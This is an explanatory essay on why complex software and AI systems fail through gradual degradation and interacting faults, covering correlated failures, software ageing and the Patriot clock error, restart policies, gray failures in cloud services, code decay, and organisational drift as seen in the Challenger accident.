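# Gradual Degradation and Component Interaction as Causes of Failure in Complex Software and AI Systems

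## Faults, failures and the argument against single causes

Complex software systems, such as those behind card payments, hospital records and large websites, consist of many programs, machines and people that depend on one another. They fail from time to time, and a few of these failures stop a business or injure someone. Many engineers and safety researchers now think serious failures come from gradual degradation that nobody notices, and from interactions between parts that do far more harm than any single flaw would alone. They think engineers are usually wrong to explain a serious failure by finding the part that broke, though this is still often done. Writers on medicine, transport and power generation made this case first, software engineers then adopted it, and some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

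### From fault to failure

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from dependability engineering, the study of when users can justifiably trust a system's service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is the event at which the service stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the fault was.

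Suppose an online shop's order program opens a database connection for every transaction, but a programmer left out the line that closes it after a refund. The missing line is the fault. Each refund then leaves an open connection that the program no longer uses and will never release, which is an error in the program's state. Once no free connections remain, customers cannot place orders and the shop has failed. That failure can in turn be an external fault for another program, such as a shipping program that stops receiving orders.

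Many errors never cause a failure. A spare component may compensate for the faulty one, or the program may overwrite a wrong value before anything reads it. The number of faults in a system is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that standards use "error" and "fault" differently. In the international standard that Khlaaf adopts, the error comes first. It can be a human action, and the fault is its manifestation in the software. If a programmer accidentally leaves out a line of code, the slip is the error and the missing line is the fault.

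A few more terms describe how a fault can lie hidden for a long time and then matter all at once.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fault | A fault that is present but has had no visible effect | The closing line is missing, but no customer has yet asked for a refund |
| Gradual degradation | A slow worsening that stays below the level of failure | Each refund leaves one free connection fewer |
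| Threshold | A level at which behaviour changes abruptly | An order goes through while one connection is free and fails when none is |
| Trigger | The event that starts a failure | A product recall brings a month's refunds in one morning |
| Feedback | A loop in which an effect acts back on its own cause | Customers whose orders hang press the button again, and the extra orders make more of them hang |
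| Nonlinear interaction | An interaction whose effect is not proportional to its inputs, or not the sum of their separate effects | Two new features, each harmless alone, together bring the server almost to a halt |

The last example follows from the arithmetic of queues. In the simplest textbook model, requests arrive at random and wait for one server, and the mean response time is the service time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. When the server is busy 80% of the time, the mean response time is 5 service times. A feature that adds nine percentage points of load raises this to about 9, and a second feature of the same size brings the load to 98% and the response time to 50. The two features together add 45 service times, although either alone would add only about 4.

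According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the design faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. Some appear only when load passes a certain level.

### The single-fault picture and its arithmetic

The older model of system failure comes from hardware. It assumes that each part has a measurable failure rate, that parts fail independently, and that the system fails when a part without a spare fails. The remedy is redundancy, because the probability that a part and its spare both fail is the product of two small probabilities, and so is much smaller than either.

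Take two servers, either of which can carry the whole service, and let each fail on a given day with probability *p* = 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability

*p*² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each server's failures come from something that strikes both at once, such as a faulty update that goes to both machines. Call this fraction β. The probability that both fail is then the shared part plus the chance of two separate failures:

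β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051.

The chance of losing both servers is then about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the figure for independent servers. Adding a third server hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would cut the probability of total failure to one in a billion, but if the shared events disable all three machines, the probability stays at about 5 in 100,000. Even a β of 0.001, meaning that one failure in a thousand is shared, doubles the chance of losing both servers compared with independent failures.

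Engineers call this the beta-factor model, and the nuclear, railway and process industries use it widely. The main difficulty is estimating β, because joint failures are too rare to provide enough data. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, assessors derive β from a scored checklist about design and operating practice.

Khlaaf explains that hardware parts wear out at random, but software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so both fail if they receive an input that activates one of those faults. A backup server running the same code therefore protects well against a disk failure but offers almost no protection against a coding error.

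One proposed answer was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter compares the outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, running one million tests on 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written independently from one specification. Each version was very reliable, but more than one version failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. An experiment on one program can't establish how large the effect is for software in general, but it does show that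 separately written versions don't necessarily fail independently, which is enough to support the objection to multiplying their failure probabilities.

Testing cannot easily show that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify a belief in independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. By a rough calculation, a tester would need about three million runs without a joint failure to establish with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a million runs. A target ten times lower would require ten times as many runs.

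Developers of AI systems use a similar form of redundancy when they ask several language models, or several copies of one model, the same question and take the majority answer. The errors are again far from independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model interpret the same teammate in a cooperative task. With Anthropic's Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, depending on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, they were wrong together 3.5 times as often. Using different models helped a little. Four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the strongest one, even though the different models were individually less accurate.

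Voting among models also depends on whether the wrong ones choose the same wrong answer, because a correct minority can still win if the errors are scattered. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of that shortfall may come from weak models outvoting a strong one, so the 87% figure is better evidence of shared error. Using models from different companies does not always prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models were also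 more likely to agree when they were wrong, so combining better models can provide less redundancy than one would expect from their individual scores.

### The argument in five premises

The case against the single-fault picture goes further than a corrected value for β. In its general form it has five premises.

1. Complex software always carries flaws, and its condition worsens unseen.
2. Its parts interact nonlinearly, so that small causes can have large effects. (The sociologist Charles Perrow built the best-known theory of accidents on interactions of this kind.)
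3. Most serious failures therefore come from combinations of faults and conditions, and not from one fault.
4. Inspecting the parts one by one therefore predicts little, and analysis has to address their interactions.
5. AI systems share these features, so their catastrophic failures will be hard to predict in the same way.

Premise 3 is meant to follow from the first two, and premise 4 from premise 3. Premise 5 extends the result by analogy to a new kind of system, so it could be false even if the first four premises were true of ordinary software.

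The most compact source for the first three is *How Complex Systems Fail*, a few pages by the physician Richard Cook. It consists of 18 numbered claims, each with a short explanation, and two footnotes. It contains no data, and its subject is patient safety. One revision has a copyright date of 1998 to 2000. Psych Safety, a website on safety research, describes it as an internal technical note that was never formally published in a journal but is quoted in fields from aviation to software incident response. It reached software through practitioners who recognised their own work in it. In *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective*, a web-operations engineer called it required reading for the industry and doubted that Cook had ever had web infrastructure in mind. Such recognition is some evidence for the claims, since these practitioners repair the systems, but it does not show how often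 the claims hold.

On premise 1, Cook writes that a complex system cannot run without multiple flaws, because removing them all is too expensive and it is hard to see before an accident which ones will contribute to it. Such systems "run in degraded mode", and they keep working because they contain spare capacity and because people make them work. This supports the first half of the premise better than the second, since a system can be degraded without getting worse. Cook describes a changing mixture of flaws, in which parts fail and people replace them continuously, not a growing total. Avižienis and colleagues explain how a system can get worse unnoticed. If it silently compensates for faulty parts, it can conceal a progressive loss of its own redundancy. For example, if one of three servers fails and the other two absorb its work, users notice nothing, either then or when a second server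 fails.

Premise 2 has the least support in the text. Cook says that "small, apparently innocuous failures join" to produce a catastrophe, and he warns that remedies made after an accident usually add coupling and complexity, which makes further latent faults possible. He does not explain how small failures combine to have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Cook is most emphatic about premise 3. Because designers surround a hazardous system with layers of defence, he argues, a single failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Several small failures must combine, and each of them is necessary. Cook therefore concludes that naming one root cause is "fundamentally wrong", which other engineers dispute. Avižienis and colleagues make the milder claim that failures, when examined, often turn out to have several coexisting faults behind them. Neither text counts how many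 failures fit this pattern. Cook cites accident reviews, which he says nearly always uncover earlier near-accidents, but if every complex system is full of flaws, a reviewer will find some in any system that has failed. To support his argument, these findings would have to be compared with those from the same search in systems that did not fail.

The two servers also pose a problem for premise 3. Of the 51 joint failures expected in a million days, 50 come from one shared event and only one from two separate faults. Dependence between parts invalidates the multiplication of probabilities on which the single-fault picture relies, and it also allows one fault to defeat every layer of defence at once. A defender of Cook can answer that sending an update to both machines together was itself a second flaw, which is a fair description of many outages. But any failure can be described as a fault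 plus the absence of something that would have stopped it. If such absences count as faults, premise 3 is true by definition. Incidents can test it only if its defenders specify in advance what counts as a separate contributing fault.

Cook's claim that safety belongs to systems and not to their components bears on premise 4. Khlaaf makes a similar point about failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the consequences. The method targets defects in components, so it does not account for failures that emerge only in the whole system. Inspecting parts therefore has limits, but it is still useful. By Cook's own account, designed safety components block most developing failures before they reach the system's operators.

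Khlaaf also argues that hardware techniques are even less suitable for machine-learning models than for ordinary software, because of the models' scale, complexity and variable behaviour. But Khlaaf does not conclude that AI failures are unpredictable, and blames much of the present difficulty on developers who release general-purpose models without defining where and how people may use them, which leaves too many applications to assess. Khlaaf proposes specifying the operating conditions first, as makers of automated vehicles do, and then looking for hazards within them. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that the difficulty will remain after that work is done.

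## How running software degrades over time

Premise 1 is that complex software always carries flaws and that its condition worsens unseen. The worsening is easiest to check in a single program that runs for days or weeks without a restart. The state that the program builds up as it runs, such as the memory it holds and the totals it keeps adding to, can deteriorate even though its code does not wear out. Engineers call this software ageing.

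### What ages in a program

The best-known cause is the memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished using. Suppose a server starts with 8 gigabytes of free memory, handles ten requests a second and leaks 20 kilobytes on each. At 200 kilobytes a second, it runs out of memory after 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Users notice nothing for most of that time. Towards the end, the operating system starts moving data from memory to disk, which is much slower, so the program slows down before it crashes. Doubling the load would halve the time to failure, while a server with no users would hardly degrade.

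Castelli et al. (2001), in IBM's research journal, list several other causes. Fragmentation splits free space into pieces too small to use. A program that needs two megabytes in one block fails if its 100 megabytes of free memory consist of one-megabyte gaps. A lock gives one program sole use of a file for a moment. If that program stops without releasing the lock, every other program that needs the file has to wait. Rounding errors accumulate when a program keeps calculating with numbers it can store only approximately.

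A restart usually clears all of these, but an engineer who restarts a hung server to restore service also erases the state that would explain the failure.

The computer scientist David Parnas used the same phrase differently in his 1994 essay *Software Aging*. He meant that a program gradually becomes less suited to its surroundings, because needs and platforms change or because successive patches introduce new errors; restarting the program does not fix this kind of aging.

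### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a missile's position it needed the time in seconds, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, much as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore added an error of

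0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error grows to about 0.34 seconds.

That delay mattered because of the range gate. Once the radar had detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated the area of sky where the object should appear next and ignored everything outside it. An error in the time moved this area away from the missile. GAO calculated by how much:

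| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to Patriot officials, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere in the report, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour. At that speed, the last figure would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

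Skeel traced the failure to an incomplete update of the program, because rounding alone does not explain it. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. Over one second, that would misplace a Scud by less than two millimetres. When the Patriot went to the Gulf, programmers adapted 20-year-old code to handle fast ballistic missiles, and their changes included a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the programmers did not add it to all of them. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the whole 0.34 seconds entered the tracking calculation.

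Skeel does not say who supplied this history, and GAO's report does not mention the incomplete change, though the two accounts agree on the size of the error. If Skeel is right, the rounding error was harmless in the original program and became dangerous when someone corrected it in only some places.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army officials thought this was unusual because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

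This degradation was easy to predict because the shift grew in proportion to time. A 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift after 20. GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out this 20-hour limit. They also had little data of their own, because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders chose not to attach external ones, fearing that these might shut the system down. The shift was discovered because the Israelis did use recorders.

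A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova write in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation* that restarting the computer every eight hours could have prevented the deaths. This would have taken up about 0.3% of the Patriot battery's operating time and kept the Scud within the range gate. The interceptor might still have missed, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all.

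### When a planned restart pays

In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed deliberately restarting long-running programs before they fail. They worked at AT&T Bell Labs and tried the method on a system that collected telephone billing data. According to Trivedi and colleagues, most telephone exchanges in the United States came to rely on a billing system that restarts itself in this way.

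A planned restart also interrupts the service, so it is worthwhile only under certain conditions. To find them, Huang, Kintala and colleagues used a model with four states, which Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, describe and extend:

- Robust: the program has just started and does not fail.
- Failure-probable: the program still works, but it has degraded and may now fail.
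- Failed: the program is down until someone repairs it.
- Restarting: the program is down for a planned restart.

The program always moves from a robust state to a failure-probable state. It then either fails or undergoes a planned restart, and in both cases it returns to the robust state.

Let *R* be the average time the program stays robust, *F* the average time from degradation to failure, *D* the average repair time and *d* the average time for a planned restart. If the operators wait for each failure, the program is down for a fraction *D*/(*R* + *F* + *D*) of the time. If they restart it as soon as it degrades, the fraction is *d*/(*R* + *d*). The planned restart therefore gives less downtime when

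*d*/*D* < *R*/(*R* + *F*).

The right-hand side is the share of its working life that a program spends in the robust state if it is not restarted. This share is small when the program keeps running for a long time after it degrades, and an early restart then loses a lot of useful running time.

A program might stay robust for 10 days on average, run for another 30 days in its degraded state before failing, and then need two hours of repair. The robust state accounts for 10 of the 40 days before failure, so a planned restart reduces downtime if it takes less than a quarter of the repair time, or 30 minutes. The table gives the expected annual downtime for several policies, assuming that each state lasts an exponentially distributed time.

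| Policy | Hours down per year |
|---|---|
| Wait for each failure | 18.2 |
| Restart as soon as the program degrades, taking 10 minutes | 6.1 |
| Restart as soon as the program degrades, taking 45 minutes | 27.3 |
| Restart after every 10 days of running, whatever the condition, taking 10 minutes | 13.9 |
| Restart after every day of running, whatever the condition, taking 10 minutes | 61.5 |

The two policies that restart the program after it degrades assume that the operators know when it has degraded. Operators who don't know have to restart it at fixed intervals, and in this example no interval does much better than 10 days. Restarting every 10 days saves about four hours a year, compared with 12 for operators who can see the degradation. Roughly two-thirds of the possible benefit therefore depends on noticing the degradation, and according to premise 1 nobody does.

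The harm from downtime also depends on when it happens. Operators can schedule a restart for the quietest hour of the night, whereas failures tend to come when the load is high. If an hour of planned downtime does only a fifth as much harm as an hour of unplanned downtime, even the 45-minute restart is better than waiting for a failure, since its 27.3 hours of downtime do as much harm as about 5.5 unplanned hours.

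Under the exponential assumption, a program that degraded a month ago is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that degraded a minute ago, so waiting brings no new information. Dohi and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to restart immediately or never. They consider it more realistic that the risk of failure rises the longer a program has been degraded, in which case it can be best to wait a certain time before restarting.

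The best restart schedule also depends on whether operators want to maximize availability or minimize lost requests. Trivedi and colleagues describe a model of a server that gradually slows down and may also crash. In their numerical examples, the restart interval that gave the highest availability lost a very high proportion of requests, and a much shorter interval lost the fewest. A slow server counts as available, but its queue fills up and it turns new requests away. They also found that the server lost fewer requests if the restart waited for the queue to empty.

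### Measuring ageing before it causes a failure

To restart at the right moment, operators have to measure how much the software has aged. Trivedi and colleagues describe an early attempt at Duke University, where a monitoring program regularly collected data on memory and other resources from nine UNIX workstations. They used the trend in each resource to estimate when it would run out. For example, if a machine has 600 megabytes of free memory and loses 25 megabytes a day, it will run out in 24 days.

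The accuracy of such an estimate depends on its assumption about future load. Suppose the machine in this example loses memory only when it is busy, at five megabytes an hour, and is busy for five hours a day. If it became busy around the clock, it would use up the 600 megabytes in five days. This is why the later paper *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* grouped the UNIX data by workload level and estimated how often the machine moved between levels, with a separate rate of use for each resource.

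Software can take weeks to age, so experimenters often speed up the process. They run the program under several loads much heavier than normal, measure how quickly it degrades under each and extrapolate to everyday use. The method works if the heavy load only accelerates normal ageing. The extrapolation can be badly wrong if the load triggers a different fault, or if the real program ages through a rare operation that the test leaves out. More recent models of restart schedules include regular inspections, so that operators base restarts on a program's condition as well as its age.

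### Why a failing component can pass its health check

Measurement helps only if it covers what users experience. Large cloud services check the health of their components automatically, often with a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends every few seconds to show that it is running. If the heartbeats stop, other software restarts or replaces the component. This works well when a component crashes, but the part of a program that sends heartbeats may keep working while the part that handles requests is stuck.

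*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user of a system, either a person or another program, finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitoring reports it as healthy.

| | Users see no problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring finds the system healthy | The system works, perhaps with a latent fault | Gray failure |
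| Monitoring finds a fault | Repair can begin before anyone suffers | Ordinary failure, and repair begins |

Ageing software often moves through the categories in this table. A memory leak, for example, starts as a latent fault and becomes a gray failure when some users notice that the program is slow. It becomes an ordinary failure and triggers automatic recovery only when the program crashes.

In one type of incident at Azure, a faulty driver cut virtual machines off from the network. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.) The physical computer could still reach the virtual machines through an internal connection and forwarded their heartbeats to the monitoring system. The monitoring system never used the broken network path, so the machines appeared healthy until a customer complained.

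Another incident began with a storage server that had almost no space left. A reporting bug hid this from the software that distributes data among the servers, which kept sending it more. The server crashed repeatedly, because restarting clears a memory leak but doesn't free storage space. After several crashes, the recovery system permanently removed the server. The remaining servers then had to hold more data, so others filled up, crashed and were removed too, until the storage service failed in a cascade. Before the storage service detected anything wrong, virtual machines that used it had been reporting more read and write errors, but these were recorded in a different service.

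Huang, Guo and colleagues also argue that gray failures can turn redundancy into a disadvantage. In a data-centre network, several core switches carry traffic between servers. If one crashes, the others take over. If it silently drops some of its packets, the routing software usually leaves it in use. Suppose a server splits each request into *m* parts, sends each part through one of *n* core switches at random and waits for nearly all the replies. The probability that a request passes through a particular switch at least once is

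1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

With 4 switches and 20 parts, this comes to 99.7%. Almost every request passes through every switch, so one bad switch can delay nearly all of them. A network with more switches is also more likely to contain a bad one.

How much harm the extra switches do depends on how severe the fault is. If the bad switch delays everything it carries, the argument holds. If it drops only one packet in a hundred, a request split into 100 parts, each sent as one packet, has about a 22% chance of losing at least one part in a network of 4 switches and about a 6% chance in a network of 16. The larger network is about four times as likely to have a bad switch, but each bad switch does about a quarter of the damage, so the extra redundancy neither helps nor hurts much.

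Huang, Guo and colleagues write that gray failure causes most cloud incidents. They base this on their own experience and give no counts. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), a talk by an Azure engineer and one of the original authors, made much the same claim seven years later, again with case studies. The claim is plausible, partly because when monitoring detects a crash and replaces the component within seconds, there may be no incident to record. Gray failures could therefore cause most incidents even if they made up a small minority of all faults.

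Monitoring can also detect a failure before users report it. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compares reports from operators with reports from users, and describes a failure on 13 July 2020 at GitHub, a website where programmers store code. GitHub began investigating at 4:06 UTC and had identified the cause by 5:53, before users in Europe and America had started work and begun to complain. Whether degradation goes unnoticed therefore depends on what the operators measure.

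Operators can narrow the gap with tests that imitate what users do, or by combining data from many machines, but both have drawbacks. Extra tests add load to a system that may already be degraded. Most latent faults never cause harm, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the dangerous ones will also go off for many harmless ones.

### Slow hardware and wrong answers

Physical components can also degrade without stopping. *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) places "fail-slow" hardware, which still works but more slowly than it should, between healthy hardware and hardware that has stopped. If 100 machines share a job equally and one runs at a tenth of its normal speed, the job takes ten times as long because it can't end until that machine finishes, although the machines together have lost less than 1% of their capacity.

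The main evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018), which collected 101 reports from engineers at 12 institutions. The incidents took place between 2000 and 2017 and involved disks, solid-state drives, processors, memory and network equipment. Some causes were inside the devices, such as faulty firmware (the software built into a component). Others were external, including clogged air filters, broken fans, vibration, and neighbouring machines that drew too much power.

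One kind of fault can also turn into another. In an example from *Fail-slow at Scale*, a corrupt buffer made a network card lose packets, and the card had to resend them. Retransmission hides such losses by delivering the data intact, so users experience the fault only as delay. Avižienis and colleagues' warning about systems that compensate silently also applies here.

The study cannot show how common slow hardware is. The engineers wrote their reports partly from memory and had no hardware performance logs to share. Each institution counted each distinct set of causes once, however often it occurred, and nobody recorded how many components had worked properly. The reports do establish that the problem affects every major type of hardware and is not peculiar to one company. An extended version with 114 reports, also called *Fail-Slow at Scale*, lists 14 institutions, whose clusters range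 from 100 machines to more than 10,000.

Hardware can also produce wrong results without slowing down. In silent data corruption, a processor or memory chip produces or stores an incorrect value and signals no error. Google, Meta and other operators of very large data centres have found individual processors that do this, some only for certain instructions or under certain operating conditions. Such a machine sends its heartbeats on time and responds as quickly as the others, so checks for crashes and slowness don't detect the fault. An operator could run every calculation on two machines and compare the results, but that would double the computation.

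Even a rare defect of this kind matters to a large operator. If one processor in 10,000 had it, a company with a million processors would own 100 defective ones. The damage can also accumulate, and restarting does not reverse it. When a program writes a wrong value to a database, the value passes into backups and later calculations, and replacing the processor does not remove it.

### The objection that each case is an ordinary bug

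A sceptic can reply that none of this calls for a theory of complex systems, because ageing is just a name for bugs that take a long time to show. The Patriot had a fault in its clock conversion, the storage servers had a fault in their capacity reports, and the virtual machines had a faulty driver. Once engineers had found these faults, they could correct them like any others.

This is largely correct for the individual case. The Army's correction took days to write, and GAO checked the calculations behind it and found that they accounted for longer running times. Repairing a memory leak removes it for good, whereas scheduled restarts leave the fault in place. Restarts can even do harm if they make a serious fault so tolerable that nobody looks for it.

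But a correction helps only after someone has found the fault, and these faults are hard to find because they do nothing at first. The Patriot's designers expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. In that time the range gate moved by a few dozen metres at most, and the battery worked. The failure required the conversion error, a run of more than 20 hours and the absence of any instrument to show the crew that the gate had moved. Similarly, the leaking server in the earlier example would pass a ten-hour test and crash in the eleventh or twelfth hour of real use. Even when a fault is found, the people who run the program cannot always correct it because, as Dohi and colleagues point out, they may not have access to the source code.

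That reply supports premise 1, but it helps the rest of the argument less than it may seem to, because engineers can anticipate long running times and missing instruments and test for them one component at a time. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot to look for other problems that might appear over long periods. A single 24-hour test before the war, with the wartime software and a simulated Scud, would probably have revealed this one. The crew could not see the gradual degradation, but it was linear, so two measurements would have been enough to predict when the battery would stop working.

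## How code and working practices drift towards failure

A restart clears a program's memory but doesn't change its source code or the habits of the people who maintain and operate it. If premise 1 is true of whole systems, the code and habits should also get worse without anyone noticing.

### Code that becomes harder to change

From 1974 onwards, the computer scientists Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady formulated laws of software evolution. The laws apply to programs that do a job in the world, such as running a payroll, and not to programs written to an exact specification. The first law is that such a program becomes less and less satisfactory unless maintainers keep adapting it. The second is that adapting the program makes it more complex unless someone works to reduce the complexity. A law added in 1996 is that the program's quality will appear to decline unless maintainers look after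 it rigorously. The word "unless" makes these laws hard to refute, because anyone who finds a program that stayed simple can assume that somebody worked to keep it that way.

Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001), in *Does Code Decay?*, looked for code decay in the records of a 15-year-old telephone-switching system with about 100 million lines of source code. More than 10,000 developers had worked on it. They counted code as decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judged by the labour and time a change took and the quality of the result. Most of their analysis covers one subsystem of about 2,500 files, grouped into 100 modules.

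In 1989, fewer than 2% of changes to this subsystem touched more than one file. By 1996 the figure was over 5%. The modules also became less independent. In 1988 they formed two clusters, and programmers who changed a module in one cluster rarely had to touch the other. By 1996 the clusters had merged. New functions that the designers had not foreseen may have caused this. Switching software, for example, originally assumed that every telephone stayed in one place. But some of the increase in multi-file changes may only reflect the subsystem's growth.

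Eick and colleagues also used each module's history to predict how many faults programmers would have to fix in it over the next two years. Large, recent changes were the best predictor. A change made a year earlier counted for less than half as much as an equally large new one (e^−0.75 ≈ 0.47). Once the model included these changes, adding the module's size or complexity did not improve it. In a second, weaker model, code that was a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults. Source code that nobody touches may therefore become more trustworthy as people find its faults.

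If a module receives the same amount of change every year, the yearly weights 1 + 0.47 + 0.22 + … add up to about 1.9, so its expected faults level off. This is an extrapolation, because the model compares modules and does not track the total over time. Levelling off fits Cook's picture of a changing mixture of flaws better than it fits steady worsening.

Eick and colleagues conclude that code does decay. They found no "dramatic, widespread decay", which did not surprise them because the product was successful and still gaining features. A system in much worse condition might not have lasted long enough to leave 15 years of records. The developers were almost unanimous that the code was getting worse.

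### Pressure towards a boundary that nobody can see

Working practices leave fewer records than code. The best-known account of how they get worse is a model by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

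No instruction fits every situation, so people keep varying how they work. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers also press for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Together these pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe operation.

A manager can see from the accounts how close the company is to bankruptcy, and staff know when they are overworked. The safety boundary is harder to locate, especially in a system with several layers of defence, where the remaining layers can hide the loss of one. Spare servers, for example, can hide the failure of another server.

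Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. The crew had changed how they docked because the ship had been transferred to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and because they were under pressure to save time. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see the whole situation.

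Suppose that a ferry company's crews make a dangerous slip on one sailing in 100, that three departments each check for it, and that each check independently misses one slip in ten. With 1,000 sailings a year, the company can expect one accident a century. If one department drops its check, the expected rate rises to one accident a decade, but that department still has a 61% chance of seeing no accidents in the next five years. If all three drop their checks, the expected rate is ten accidents a year. Each department dropped a check that looked redundant, and that would have been nearly redundant if the other two had kept theirs.

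Rasmussen concludes that removing the act that set off an accident does little good, because another ordinary variation would have set it off later. Wider safety margins may not help much either, since people adapt and use them up. He recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. This approach treats safety as a problem of control, an idea Nancy Leveson later built into a method of analysis.

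The model is a diagram without units, so it can't show how fast work is moving or how much margin remains. Safety campaigns push the other way while they last, so the model doesn't imply that every organisation gets worse. Rasmussen supports it with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and in all of these the work had already crossed the boundary.

### When a warning sign becomes normal

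In Rasmussen's model, people can approach the boundary without any warning, but the shuttle engineers studied by the sociologist Diane Vaughan had warnings for years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights and judged the shuttle safe to fly each time.

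Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a warning sign because nothing has gone wrong yet. *System Effects* explains why signs of damage to the shuttle did not alarm engineers at the time. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they were convinced that they had solved the problem. They did not expect very unusual damage to happen again, and they took damage that had become common as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

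Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, so this was not a cover-up. But senior managers depended on the project's own engineers for analysis, a dependence Vaughan calls structural secrecy, and each decision to accept the damage helped justify the next.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. That record was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a one-in-25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

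In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from a piece of foam, after years of accepting similar foam strikes. The investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. They used Vaughan's earlier study for the comparison and she worked on their staff, so the second case isn't independent confirmation of her theory. Vaughan also records that NASA always stopped flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Its engineers had misjudged two particular faults rather than become careless in general.

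### When the rules themselves move

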